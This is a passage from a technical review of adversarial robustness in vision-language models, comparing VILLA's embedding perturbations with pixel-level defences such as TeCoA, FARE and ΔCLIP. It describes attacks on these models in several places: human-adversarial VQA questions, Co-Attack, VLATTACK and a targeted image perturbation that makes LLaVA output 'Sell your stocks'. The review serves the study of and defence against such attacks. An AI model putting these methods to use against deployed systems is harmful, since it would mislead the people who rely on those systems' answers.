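Two adversarial benchmarks of the kind Li and colleagues had lacked appeared the next year, both made by people trying to fool a model. For *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021), crowdworkers looked at a photo and typed questions until MoViE+MCAN, the winner of the 2020 VQA Challenge, got one wrong. Two other people then checked that the answer was wrong and that the question made sense, with a third to settle disagreements. Ten more people supplied correct answers.

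It took about five tries to find a question that fooled the model. The final dataset, AdVQA, has 46,807 such questions. Many are about counting or small details, such as "How many cartoon drawings are present on the cat's tie?" About 36 percent of the test questions have a number as the answer, compared with 12 percent in ordinary VQA.

Sheng and colleagues fine-tuned each model with three random seeds. Their preprint used a smaller version of the dataset, and its scores differ from the final ones:

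| Model | VQA, preprint | AdVQA, preprint | VQA, final | AdVQA, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNITER-base | 71.87 | 25.16 | 70.67 | 27.56 |
| VILLA-base | 70.94 | 25.14 | 71.17 | 27.55 |
| UNITER-large | 73.57 | 26.94 | 73.58 | 29.66 |
| VILLA-large | 72.29 | 25.79 | 72.02 | 28.59 |

On AdVQA, VILLA scored no better than UNITER at the base size and about a point lower at the large size. All four models scored lower than a rule that uses only the question's type and gives the most common answer for it ("no", "2" or "unanswerable"). That rule scores 31.86 on the final test set, and people score 89.01.

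Sheng and colleagues suggest that VILLA may resist computed attacks but not human ones. Their experiment includes no computed attacks, so the claim about those is a guess. AdVQA is also only partly a test of adversarial robustness, because crowdworkers wrote its questions to fool one trained copy of MoViE+MCAN. For every other model, including VILLA, it is a fixed set of difficult questions. The copy the crowdworkers faced scored 13.89, while copies of the same architecture trained with other seeds averaged 30.02.

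#### Why did VILLA trail on ordinary questions?

VILLA also scored lower than UNITER on ordinary VQA in three of the four comparisons, although Gan and colleagues had found that it scored higher at both model sizes. For the base model, the lower score is probably due to chance. In the preprint, VILLA-base's score varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.25 points, which is more than the 0.93-point gap, and in the final version VILLA-base scored higher than UNITER-base.

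Chance is unlikely to explain why VILLA-large scored lower than UNITER-large. The gap was 1.28 points in the preprint, where the standard deviations were 0.39 for VILLA and 0.21 for UNITER, and 1.56 points in the final version. The settings are a more likely cause. Sheng and colleagues used the published configurations without further tuning, on a somewhat different training set, while Gan and colleagues had tuned VILLA's step length and KL weight for each task. Sheng and colleagues also chose each model's checkpoint by its AdVQA score, and that checkpoint may not be the best one for ordinary questions.

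Or they may have used only VILLA's adversarially pretrained weights and fine-tuned them without adversarial training. They report a single training time of about two hours for both UNITER and VILLA, although adversarial fine-tuning should take about three times as long. Ordinary fine-tuning would remove most of VILLA's expected gain, but it wouldn't explain a score below UNITER's. At the least, VILLA's advantage seems to depend on careful tuning.

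#### A second dataset, with VILLA ahead

Li, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial VQA*, collected 243,000 questions in three rounds. Three of the four authors had also worked on VILLA. In each round, crowdworkers tried to fool a model chosen at random from LXMERT, UNITER-base and UNITER-large. The team retrained the models on the new questions before the next round. Retraining did not make the models harder to fool, and workers needed only 1.6 tries per image on average throughout. The workers were also far more effective than some automatic attacks. Textfooler, which replaces words with synonyms, lowered accuracy only from 69.1 to 67.8.

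| Model | Did workers attack it? | VQA | Adversarial VQA | Adversarial VQA, after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | No | 67.60 | 19.71 | 22.78 |
| ClipBERT | No | 69.08 | 21.16 | 24.35 |
| UNITER-base | Yes | 72.70 | 18.81 | 24.10 |
| VILLA-base | No | 73.37 | 19.68 | 26.08 |

VILLA leads UNITER by 0.87 points without training on the new questions. But UNITER is at a disadvantage here, because the workers selected questions that it gets wrong. BUTD, a much weaker model that the workers never tried to fool, does as well as VILLA. VILLA's lead of 1.98 points after training on the new questions is more convincing, because it then beats all the other models. That training also increases its lead on ordinary VQA, to 1.62 points, so most of the improvement again looks like a general gain in accuracy.

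Li, Lei and colleagues argue that embedding noise cannot help much here because it does not change the kinds of questions and objects in the training data. In a sample of 900 questions, about 30 percent required counting and 15 percent required reading text in the image. Training on slightly shifted features of the same photos will not teach a model to read a sign if it can't already. Training on the new questions raised UNITER's score by 5.29 points, six times the gain from VILLA without those questions.

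On the older test sets, however, VILLA helped about as much as extra training data. Adding the Adversarial VQA questions to UNITER's training raised its score from 64.56 to 65.42 on VQA-Rephrasings and from 56.80 to 57.93 on VQA-Introspect. VILLA, which used no new questions, scored 65.35 and 58.29.

### How newer models do

Larger models with more pretraining have improved scores on these tests much more than embedding noise did. In *FRAMES-VQA*, Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned PaliGemma-3B, a Google model with about 3 billion parameters, on ordinary VQA questions without adversarial training. The model scored 49.82 on AdVQA's validation questions, compared with 29.36 for VILLA-base and 88.46 for people.

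PaliGemma also reached 78.90 on VQA-Rephrasings, about 13 points above VILLA-base. But that is around 7 points below its score of 86.29 on ordinary VQA, a drop at least as large as UNITER's. The comparison is rough because the 86.29 covers the whole validation set, not just the questions that have rewordings. Huang and colleagues also tried FTP, a fine-tuning method that keeps the weights close to their pretrained values. It raised the AdVQA score to 50.99 but lowered the ordinary VQA score to 81.77.

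Newer tests of this kind no longer rely on fooling one particular model. *NaturalBench* (2024) pairs two similar photos with two questions whose answers differ between the photos, so a model cannot do well without using the images. People scored above 90 percent, and GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, scored more than 50 points lower. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on half of the questions raised its score on the other half by 10 points. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o, so the gap with people is probably smaller now.

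## Does training on perturbed image features protect against attacks on pixels?

Two of the four NeurIPS 2020 reviewers of the VILLA paper by Gan and colleagues asked whether the model would withstand attacks on its real inputs. One meant attacks in which "inputs, not embeddings, are adversarially perturbed". The other pointed out that adversarial training was originally meant to stop attacks, and suggested testing VILLA on reworded questions and under standard attacks on pixels and words. Gan and colleagues added the test on reworded questions but left the attacks to future work, explaining that it is hard to carry gradients reliably from the transformer back into the image network and to alter a question so that it still fits the photo.

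In their 2022 survey, Nguyen and colleagues discuss VILLA under the heading "Adversarial Defense" but report no test of it under attack. No one seems to have published a pixel attack on a VILLA model.

VILLA's published settings are unlikely to give much protection against attacks on pixels. The perturbations are probably far too small to match the changes an attacker can cause in the features, and they don't reproduce some of the ways an object detector fails.

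### How large the radius would have to be

Write $g$ for the image network and $x$ for the pixels of a photo. Suppose an attacker may change every pixel value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels, a common limit in research on image classifiers. The features that the attacker can produce form a reachable set:

$$R(x) = \{\, g(x+\eta) \;:\; \|\eta\|_\infty \le 8/255 \,\}$$

Here $\|\eta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. Training on perturbed features guarantees protection if the ball of radius $\epsilon$ around $g(x)$ contains all of $R(x)$ and the model answers correctly everywhere in that ball. If part of $R(x)$ lies outside the ball, the model may still answer correctly there, but its training does not ensure that it will.

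The size of $R(x)$ depends on how much the image network magnifies changes. Its Lipschitz constant $C$ is the smallest number for which

$$\|g(x) - g(x')\|_2 \le C\,\|x - x'\|_2$$

holds for every pair of images. If $C$ is 5, a pixel change of length 1 never shifts the features by more than 5. An attacker limited to pixel changes of length $\rho$ can therefore shift the features by at most $C\rho$, and $\epsilon \ge C\rho$ is enough to cover the attack. A smaller radius may do for a particular photo, because $C$ describes the worst pair of images anywhere.

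A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Changing each by 8/255 gives a total length of

$$\rho = \frac{8}{255}\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 12.2$$

On VQA, VILLA takes three steps of length 0.001, so its search moves the features by at most 0.003 from the random start, and only 0.002 of this enters training. For 0.003 to cover the attack, $C$ would have to be below 0.00025, which means the detector would have to shrink every pixel change about 4,000-fold. VILLA's longest steps, 0.1 for the large model on VCR, add up to 0.3, which would still require the detector to shrink changes about 40-fold. Detectors also tend to take larger images, and doubling the width and height doubles $\rho$.

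Deep networks can easily magnify changes. The product of the largest stretch each layer can cause is an upper bound on $C$. If each of 100 layers could stretch a change by up to 10 percent, this bound would be almost 14,000. The true value of $C$ is usually much lower, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most.

#### Why the comparison is only illustrative

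Lengths in pixel space and feature space have different units. Multiplying all the features by 1,000 and adjusting the next layer to match would multiply $C$ by 1,000 without changing the model's answers. The perturbation's size therefore matters relative to the size of the features, but Gan and colleagues give neither the radius $\epsilon$ nor typical feature lengths.

*Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering* (2017) gives a rough idea of scale. It describes an older VQA model that used features from the same kind of detector and rescaled them to length 1. A shift of 0.003 changes the direction of such a feature by at most 0.17 degrees. VILLA measures the perturbation over all the regions of a photo together, so a shift spread evenly over 36 regions would move each by only 0.0005. The VCR figure of 0.3 could have a much larger effect, turning a single feature by up to 17 degrees. UNITER's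 features may have quite different lengths, so these angles may not hold for them.

The unpublished radius also sets the length of the random start, which could be much longer than 0.003, but very little of that length would lie in the direction an attacker would choose. With 36 regions of 2,048 numbers each, the features have 73,728 dimensions, and a random vector typically has only 1/272 of its length along any given direction. A random start of length 1 would thus push the features about 0.004 in the direction of the attack.

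### What an added vector can't represent

The calculation so far assumes that small pixel changes cause small feature changes. An object detector can violate this assumption, because it also selects which parts of the photo to keep.

*In Defense of Grid Features for Visual Question Answering* (2020) notes that Faster R-CNN selects regions in two rounds. Only features from regions selected in both rounds reach the question-answering model. Suppose the detector keeps boxes with a confidence of at least 0.20, and the frisbee's box scores 0.201. A tiny pixel change that lowers the score to 0.199 removes the frisbee from the model's input. No finite $C$ can describe this jump, however small the attacker's budget.

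VILLA's perturbations never remove an image region. One of UNITER's pretraining tasks has a similar effect to removing regions, because it replaces the features of randomly chosen regions with zeros. That may help a little, but an attacker would choose the region that matters most for the question rather than one at random.

An attack can also move a box, changing both the region feature, which is an average over the box, and the box's coordinates, which VILLA does not perturb. If the detector places the frisbee beside the dog instead of in its mouth, the photo therefore falls outside the training in two ways.

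Changed labels matter more for Oscar, another model of the period, than for UNITER, which doesn't use them when it answers a question. Oscar's input includes the detected object labels, placed between the words and the image regions. If an attack made the detector label the frisbee a plate, Oscar would receive a different word, and no small shift of an image feature is equivalent to that.

Other image networks avoid the selection problem. *In Defense of Grid Features* converts the detector back into an ordinary network that outputs one feature for each cell of a fixed grid, and reports accuracy similar to that of region features. Because a grid has no boxes that could be lost, $C$ is finite, though perhaps still large.

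ViLT is simpler still, since its patch vectors come from one linear map. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, so a budget of 8/255 allows a change of length up to 1.74 per patch. For a linear map, $C$ is the largest singular value, which a standard routine can compute. Someone training ViLT on perturbed patch vectors could therefore choose a radius that provably covers the pixel attack.

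### The image network stays as fragile as before

The reachable set $R(x)$ depends only on the photo, the detector and the attacker's budget. VILLA's training leaves the detector frozen, so the set is the same for VILLA and UNITER. Any pixel change that makes the detector miss the frisbee does so for both models. VILLA's training can change only how the transformer responds to the damaged features.

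An attacker who can't pass gradients from the answer back to the pixels, the difficulty that Gan and colleagues mention, can attack the detector alone without knowing anything about the transformer. Many models of the period used the same kind of public detector, so one altered photo might work against several of them.

Later work suggests that even fine-tuning the image network may not remove such weaknesses. *VLATTACK* (Yin, Ye and colleagues, 2023) assumes that an attacker has a public pretrained model but can only query the version a company has fine-tuned on private data. The image attack searches for pixel changes that make the pretrained model's internal vectors as different as possible from those of the clean photo, measured by the angle between them in every block of the image encoder and of the transformer. It doesn't need the correct answer. If the altered photo fails to change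 the fine-tuned model's answer, the method changes the words, and then the photo and words together.

Yin and colleagues tested this attack on five models, including ViLT and CLIP, and six tasks. On every task, it succeeded more often than the earlier attacks they compared it with. Fine-tuning had updated all the weights of the attacked models, so an attack should carry over at least as easily to a detector whose weights never change.

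### A large enough radius would work, at a price

If $C$ is finite, feature perturbations can in principle cover pixel attacks. Training would need to use a radius of $C\rho$, search well enough to find the worst points within it, and keep the model's loss low everywhere in that region. The model would then resist every pixel attack within the budget, even though training never changed a pixel.

Training on a ball of that size lowers accuracy, because the ball also contains many features that no attacker can produce. Suppose an image network outputs only two numbers, $u$ and $v$, and an attack within the budget can shift $u$ by up to 1 but $v$ by only 0.01. For cats $v$ is 0.5, and for dogs it is −0.5. A classifier that uses only $v$ is always right, and no pixel attack within the budget can change its prediction. But a ball that covers the attack needs a radius of 1, which is enough to turn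 the cat's $v$ into the dog's. Training on that ball makes the classifier ignore $v$ and rely on $u$, even if $u$ predicts the class much less accurately.

Training could avoid this waste by allowing only the feature shifts that small pixel changes can cause. To first order, a pixel change $\eta$ shifts the features by $J\eta$, where the matrix $J$ contains the derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels. But finding the worst such shift requires derivatives through the image network at every step, so stored region features would no longer save any computation. This would effectively be adversarial training on pixels, except that the image network might stay frozen.

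VILLA's settings come from experiments that measured clean accuracy. Someone designing a defence would instead derive the radius from the attacker's budget, but that radius might well lower the accuracy that VILLA was designed to raise. Ribeiro and colleagues saw such a loss in kernel regression when the radius was too large.

### Pixel attacks on similar models

The closest evidence comes from newer models trained without perturbed embeddings. In *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022) attacked ALBEF, TCL and CLIP, which process the whole image without an object detector. ALBEF and TCL have an image encoder, a text encoder, and a third encoder that fuses their outputs, much as UNITER's transformer combines regions and words. CLIP has only the image and text encoders and compares their outputs.

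The attacker could change each pixel value by at most 2/255, a quarter of the budget above, and replace one word. PGD chose the pixel changes in ten steps. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know which input is the better one to change, and which of the model's internal vectors the attack should push away from their clean values. For ALBEF, they recorded these success rates in percent when it had to find the right caption for a photo (on Flickr30k) or judge whether a photo implies a sentence (on SNLI-VE):

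| Vectors under attack | Captions: word | Captions: pixels | Captions: both | Implication: word | Implication: pixels | Implication: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate encoders, summary vector | 10.10 | 48.70 | 64.80 | 26.65 | 25.52 | 38.99 |
| Separate encoders, all vectors | 7.30 | 59.20 | 66.40 | 20.74 | 31.78 | 39.53 |
| Fusion encoder, summary vector | 13.70 | 20.50 | 35.90 | 34.36 | 39.51 | 50.90 |
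| Fusion encoder, all vectors | 7.70 | 60.00 | 65.70 | 33.17 | 42.28 | 52.72 |

The second row is the most relevant to VILLA because its image vectors enter the fusion encoder, as UNITER's region features do. A pixel change of 2/255 moved these vectors far enough to spoil 59.2 percent of the caption searches, although the attack used no information about the correct caption. The reachable set of an ordinary image encoder is evidently large enough to matter, even when the pixel changes are small.

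In caption search, attacking pixels worked far better than changing a single word, but in most of the implication tests it worked only somewhat better. Attacks that change only words raise different problems, because an attacker can't take small steps between words. Zhang and colleagues report that attacking all the image vectors consistently worked better than attacking the summary vector, but TCL is an exception on the implication task. The attack on its image encoder succeeded 29.78 percent of the time with the summary vector and 18.98 percent with all vectors. ALBEF held up better at finding the region that a phrase describes, where no attack in this comparison succeeded more than 22.33 percent of the time.

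The choice of image network made some difference. On the Flickr30k caption search, pixel attacks succeeded 63.3 percent of the time against CLIP with a ResNet-101 and 56.2 percent with a vision transformer. UNITER's detector is also built on a ResNet-101 but was trained differently.

#### Attacking both inputs together

Changing the photo and the text separately can backfire, because the two changes may push the fused vectors in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues designed Co-Attack to avoid this. It first picks the replacement word, then searches for pixels that work well together with it. With $x$ and $t$ for the clean photo and text, $x'$ and $t'$ for the altered ones, and $E$ for the fusion encoder's output, it maximises

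$$D\big(E(x',t'),\,E(x,t')\big) + 3\,D\big(E(x',t'),\,E(x,t)\big)$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence. The first term makes the pixel change matter once the word has changed, and the second pushes the combined result away from the original.

On the implication task, Zhang and colleagues also attacked the model's final scores instead of its internal vectors. A pixel attack alone succeeded against ALBEF 77.30 percent of the time. Adding an independently chosen word change lowered this to 70.57 percent, and Co-Attack raised it to 79.27 percent, so most of the damage still came from the pixels. Coordination helped more for CLIP with a vision transformer, raising the success rate in caption search from 64.0 to 73.8 percent.

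VILLA perturbs only one modality at a time during training, so it also doesn't train the model on attacks that perturb image and text together. Even if each perturbation in such an attack stayed within the radius, the model wouldn't have trained on the combination.

### Perturbing the hidden layers of image classifiers

Before VILLA, researchers had tried perturbing internal vectors in image classifiers, and some measured how this affected sensitivity to pixel changes. In *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, Sankaranarayanan, Chellappa and colleagues (2017) perturbed many layers at once, mainly to improve accuracy on clean images. They describe the gain in adversarial robustness as a by-product.

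The method needs no extra passes through the network. During the backward pass for one batch of images, each perturbed layer stores the sign of the gradient that reaches it. When the next batch comes through, the layer adds a small multiple of that stored sign to its output. The stored gradient comes from different images, which in a shuffled dataset mostly show other classes, so the perturbation tends to push each image towards a wrong class. In a visual comparison on a trained network, these perturbations mixed up two classes of images, while random ones of the same strength left them easy to separate.

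In a small experiment, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on grey-scale CIFAR-10 images. The network correctly classified 39.5 percent of clean test images after ordinary training, 40.5 percent after one-step adversarial training on pixels, and 43.3 percent after training with perturbed hidden layers.

They then measured how strongly each network's internal representation reacts to small pixel changes in different directions. The strongest reaction is a local version of $C$. Training on pixels dampened the reaction in every direction, while training on hidden layers strongly dampened only the weaker reactions. An attacker looks for the direction that produces the strongest reaction, so this difference may explain why the pixel-trained network was slightly more robust and the network trained on hidden layers was more accurate. On larger networks, Sankaranarayanan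 and colleagues report robustness comparable to that of traditional adversarial training.

That result doesn't carry over to VILLA, because training with a perturbation makes only the layers after it more robust. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues added perturbations throughout the network and trained all of its weights, so most of the image-processing layers were trained on perturbed inputs. VILLA adds its perturbation after the entire detector and doesn't train the detector's roughly one hundred layers, which can magnify a pixel change.

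Training against pixel attacks doesn't automatically protect against attacks on hidden layers either. In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) found that classifiers trained to resist pixel attacks were still easily fooled by small perturbations of their hidden layers. This fits the idea of a reachable set, since pixel training exposes a network to the hidden vectors that altered images can produce, while the hidden-layer attack also uses others.

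Kumari and colleagues responded with latent adversarial training, which fine-tunes the pixel-trained classifier to make its hidden layers robust as well. They also used the hidden layers' vulnerability to build a new attack that constructs adversarial images. Their method uses hidden-layer perturbations to supplement adversarial training on pixels, not to replace it.

### When a failed attack proves nothing

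If a PGD attack on VILLA's pixels barely reduced its accuracy, the model might be robust, or the attack might have had no useful gradient to follow, a problem called gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned in the title of a 2018 paper, which Gan and colleagues cite, that masked gradients "give a false sense of security".

A detector's decision to keep or drop a box has no useful gradient, because a slight change in confidence usually has no effect until the box disappears. If the region features were computed in advance and stored, no gradient reaches the pixels at all. An attack program that treated the missing gradient as zero would leave the photo unchanged, and the model would appear perfectly robust even if it weren't.

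Confident predictions can also make the gradient too small for PGD to use. If a logistic classifier has a margin of 20 on some photo and a weight vector of length 1,000, a pixel change of length 0.021 is enough to flip its answer. But the gradient of the loss is proportional to one minus the probability of the correct answer, which is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. In 32-bit arithmetic, the computer may round that probability to exactly 1 and the gradient to 0. PGD then doesn't move, so the classifier passes the test despite being very fragile.

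A model trained against a short search can also learn to keep the loss low at the few points that two or three steps reach, or to distort the gradient so that the steps don't find higher loss, while the loss remains high elsewhere within the radius. There is no evidence that VILLA does this, but training with three steps can't rule it out.

Several checks can expose masked gradients:

- Raise the pixel budget until the attacker can replace the photo altogether. Accuracy should then collapse, and if it doesn't, the attack is broken.
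- Create the altered photos on UNITER and show them to VILLA. If they fool VILLA more often than photos made with its own gradients, those gradients are misleading.
- Push the internal vectors away from their clean values, as Zhang and colleagues and Yin and colleagues do, since these can still have useful gradients when the final prediction is saturated.
- For a detector, hold the selected boxes fixed while computing the gradient, then run the full detector again on the altered photo.

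The last two would also let researchers measure how far the region features move under attack and compare that distance with the radius used in training.

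## What does adversarial training on pixels achieve by comparison?

Researchers have measured the protection that adversarial training on pixels gives against attacks. When an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 4/255, the multimodal language model LLaVA gets almost no VQA questions right with the ordinary CLIP image encoder, but roughly 30 to 65 percent right with encoders trained on attacked pixels. The versions of this training that need less compute lower clean accuracy by several points, whereas VILLA's perturbed embeddings slightly raised it.

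### Where the perturbation enters and where the loss is computed

CLIP's image encoder $\phi$ and text encoder $\psi$ map photos and sentences into the same embedding space. To classify a photo, a program writes a prompt for each class, such as "A photo of a dog", and picks the class whose prompt embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the photo's embedding. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no training on the dataset's labels. LLaVA and a similar model, OpenFlamingo, pass the output of the same frozen CLIP image encoder to a language model.

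A weak encoder therefore exposes every model built on it. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) altered photos to attack OpenFlamingo and then showed them to LLaVA. LLaVA's caption score fell from about 115 to 25.5, although the two models have different language models and connecting layers. In *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023) attacked only the image encoder, with a budget of 8/255. The share of InstructBLIP's captions that retrieved a correct human caption fell from 37.8 to 1.9 percent. Answers to questions were affected much less, probably because the attack targeted the photo's main content and many questions were about something else. When Schlarmann and colleagues attacked LLaVA's answers directly, its VQA accuracy dropped to zero at half that budget.

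The two main methods for making the encoder robust are TeCoA and FARE. Both perturb pixels but compute the loss on the resulting embedding, so it is easy to confuse them with embedding-space training. (The subtitle of *Robust CLIP* even begins "Unsupervised Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Vision Embeddings".)

| Method | What the search perturbs | What the loss compares |
|---|---|---|
| VILLA | Region features or token embeddings | The model's answer with the correct one, and with its answer to the clean input |
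| TeCoA | Pixels | The attacked photo's embedding with the embeddings of class names |
| FARE | Pixels | The attacked photo's embedding with the original encoder's embedding of the clean photo |

In TeCoA and FARE, gradients run from the embedding back through the whole image encoder to the pixels. Every shifted embedding in training therefore comes from an altered photo, which is not true of VILLA's shifted region features.

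### TeCoA: keep the photo near its class name

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training. Let $x_i$ be a training photo with class $y_i$, $z_i$ its attacked version, and $t_k$ the prompt for class $k$. TeCoA solves

$$\min_{\phi}\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|z_i-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z_i),\,\psi(t_{y_i}))}}{\sum_{k} e^{\cos(\phi(z_i),\,\psi(t_k))}}$$

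The attack moves the photo's embedding away from the right class name and towards wrong ones, and training moves it back. The text encoder $\psi$ stays fixed. The original version used a budget of only 1/255 and two PGD steps, according to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025). Mao and colleagues report an average gain of more than 31 points in accuracy under attack across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

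Schlarmann and colleagues point out two weaknesses. First, training uses only ImageNet's class names, so it may distort the embeddings of anything that ImageNet lacks. Second, the loss depends on the cosine, which measures only an embedding's direction, so training could scale every embedding by any factor without changing the loss. LLaVA does not normalise the embeddings, so it would then receive unfamiliar inputs.

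### FARE: keep the photo near its old embedding

FARE, by Schlarmann and colleagues, needs neither labels nor text. It keeps a copy of the original encoder, $\phi_{\text{org}}$, and minimises

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi,x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The clean photo is one of the allowed $z$, so a small loss means that the new encoder embeds clean photos almost as the old one did. Anyone can then swap the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining the rest of the model. The loss also limits how far an attacker can move the embedding, whereas VILLA leaves the set of reachable features as large as before.

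Schlarmann and colleagues prove that staying close preserves zero-shot classification too. The cosine between a photo and any text $t$ changes by at most

$$\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2}\,\big\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2$$

If the original embedding has length 10 and fine-tuning moves it by 0.5, no cosine changes by more than 0.1.

FARE computes its loss only on the encoder's summary vector, yet the protection carries over to LLaVA, which reads the vectors of all the image patches. Including every vector in the loss used more memory and compute but brought no improvement.

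#### Accuracy with and without an attack

Schlarmann and colleagues trained both methods on ImageNet, with the size of CLIP that LLaVA uses. They tested them with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. The zero-shot columns show average accuracy on 13 datasets not used for fine-tuning.

| Encoder (training budget) | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | Zero-shot, clean | Zero-shot, 2/255 | Zero-shot, 4/255 |
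|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 80.2 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE (2/255) | 74.2 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 75.2 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE (4/255) | 70.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

At the larger training budget, FARE lowers clean zero-shot accuracy by 12 points and TeCoA lowers it by 19. The drop varies a lot between datasets. On car models, accuracy falls from 77.9 to 63.8 with FARE and to 37.9 with TeCoA. On satellite images, it falls from 62.6 to about 20 with either.

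FARE's half-point lead over TeCoA under the 4/255 attack comes from PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images on which FARE scores about 50 percent, or chance, with or without the attack. Without PCAM, the averages are 31.0 for FARE and 30.9 for TeCoA. The lead is therefore not good evidence that FARE protects better, and its main advantage is that it preserves more of CLIP's clean accuracy.

Both methods remain standard baselines. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (October 2026) compares its fine-tuning method with them.

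#### Inside LLaVA

Replacing LLaVA's encoder with the FARE encoder trained at 4/255 lowered clean VQA accuracy from 74.5 to 68.3 and raised accuracy under a 4/255 attack from 0.0 to 30.5. With TeCoA's encoder, clean accuracy was 63.2 and accuracy under attack was 31.7. Captions of COCO photos were scored with CIDEr, which measures similarity to human captions and can exceed 100. The clean score fell from 115.5 to 102.4 with FARE and to 88.3 with TeCoA. Under attack, the score rose from 3.1 to 40.9 with FARE and to 35.3 with TeCoA.

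Schlarmann and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA output a particular sentence, such as "Sell your stocks", in response to an altered photo. With ordinary CLIP, the attack succeeded on all 150 attempts, even at 2/255. With either encoder trained at 4/255, it never succeeded at budgets up to 4/255. The attack ran for 10,000 steps and was much less successful with 500, so a shorter test would have made ordinary CLIP look safer than it is.

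A low success rate can also mean that the model makes little use of the photo. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that, under a similar attack at 4/255, LLaVA with TeCoA never produced the attacker's sentence, but its captions scored only 65.2.

### Adversarial training on web-scale data

Fine-tuning with FARE takes two passes through ImageNet and uses about 0.2 percent of the computation that went into training CLIP. Wang and colleagues suspected that such short training on one dataset overfits to it, so they trained a new CLIP model, ΔCLIP, on attacked images from the start.

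The training data come from DataComp-1B, a collection of captioned web images. Training has three stages. The first covers about 5.1 billion samples, with images 112 pixels wide and two PGD steps. The second covers about 512 million samples, with images 224 pixels wide and three steps. The third covers about 128 million samples, with images 336 pixels wide and four steps. The perturbation budget is 4/255 in the first two stages and 8/255 in the third. The text encoder learns from clean data beforehand and stays frozen throughout.

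ΔCLIP classifies 74.8 percent of clean ImageNet photos correctly and 60.0 percent under a 4/255 attack, compared with 70.8 and 35.4 percent for FARE in the same tests. Under attack, ΔCLIP also scores higher than FARE on car models (88.0 versus 12.7) but lower on satellite images (5.0 versus 11.1).

Wang and colleagues then built ΔLLaVA, a version of LLaVA that uses ΔCLIP. They also trained two versions, called Δ²LLaVA, on attacked photos during instruction tuning, the stage in which LLaVA learns to follow requests. The attack changes a photo's pixels so that the language model predicts the wrong next word, and training teaches the model to predict the right word despite the change.

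| Model (budget in instruction tuning) | COCO captions: clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | VQA: clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 71.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA with FARE | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 66.4 | 30.5 | 20.7 |
| ΔLLaVA (none) | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 59.6 | 41.1 |
| Δ²LLaVA (4/255) | 116.6 | 104.4 | 79.8 | 73.8 | 64.9 | 43.9 |
| Δ²LLaVA (8/255) | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 69.5 | 61.0 | 52.4 |

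ΔLLaVA keeps about 80 percent of its VQA accuracy under a 4/255 attack, while FARE keeps less than half. On clean images of equal size, ΔLLaVA scores 75.9 on VQA and ordinary LLaVA scores 76.6, a loss of less than a point. ΔLLaVA appears more accurate than ordinary LLaVA in the comparison here, where the ordinary model takes smaller images. Adversarial instruction tuning adds more protection but lowers clean accuracy, especially at 8/255.

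The comparison with FARE doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial pretraining, because ΔCLIP also has about twice as many parameters as the CLIP model that FARE fine-tunes, takes larger images, trains on different data, and uses an extra captioning loss.

#### Using robust encoders that already exist

In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) avoided the compute needed for pretraining by using large public encoders that other researchers had trained adversarially, first on web data and then on ImageNet. They trained LLaVA's connecting layers and language model around these encoders on unattacked photos. With the largest encoder, the COCO caption score under attack at 4/255 was 76.6, compared with 35.1 for FARE. But the clean score was lower, at 110.4 compared with 117.3, and accuracy on questions about text in photos was 24.3, compared with 33.4 for FARE and 44.1 for CLIP.

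(FARE's caption score at 4/255 is 40.9, 52.8 or 35.1, depending on the paper. Each team attacked its own random sample of 500 photos, so scores are comparable only within a paper.)

Robustness to pixel attacks didn't carry over to distribution shift. The same study added fog, blur and other ordinary damage to COCO photos and measured how much the caption score fell between the mildest and most severe levels. For fog, it fell 14 percent with CLIP, 84 percent with FARE and 57 percent with the largest robust encoder. For reduced contrast, the drops were 31, 94 and 96 percent. Random pixel noise is the damage most like what the large encoder was trained on, and the encoder withstood it slightly better than CLIP.

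Adding an ordinary CLIP encoder alongside the robust one restored clean accuracy but removed the protection, because an attacker needs only one vulnerable encoder to reach the language model. Under a simpler 4/255 attack, the caption score was 93.2 with the robust encoder alone and 18.1 with both.

### Does staying close to CLIP limit robustness?

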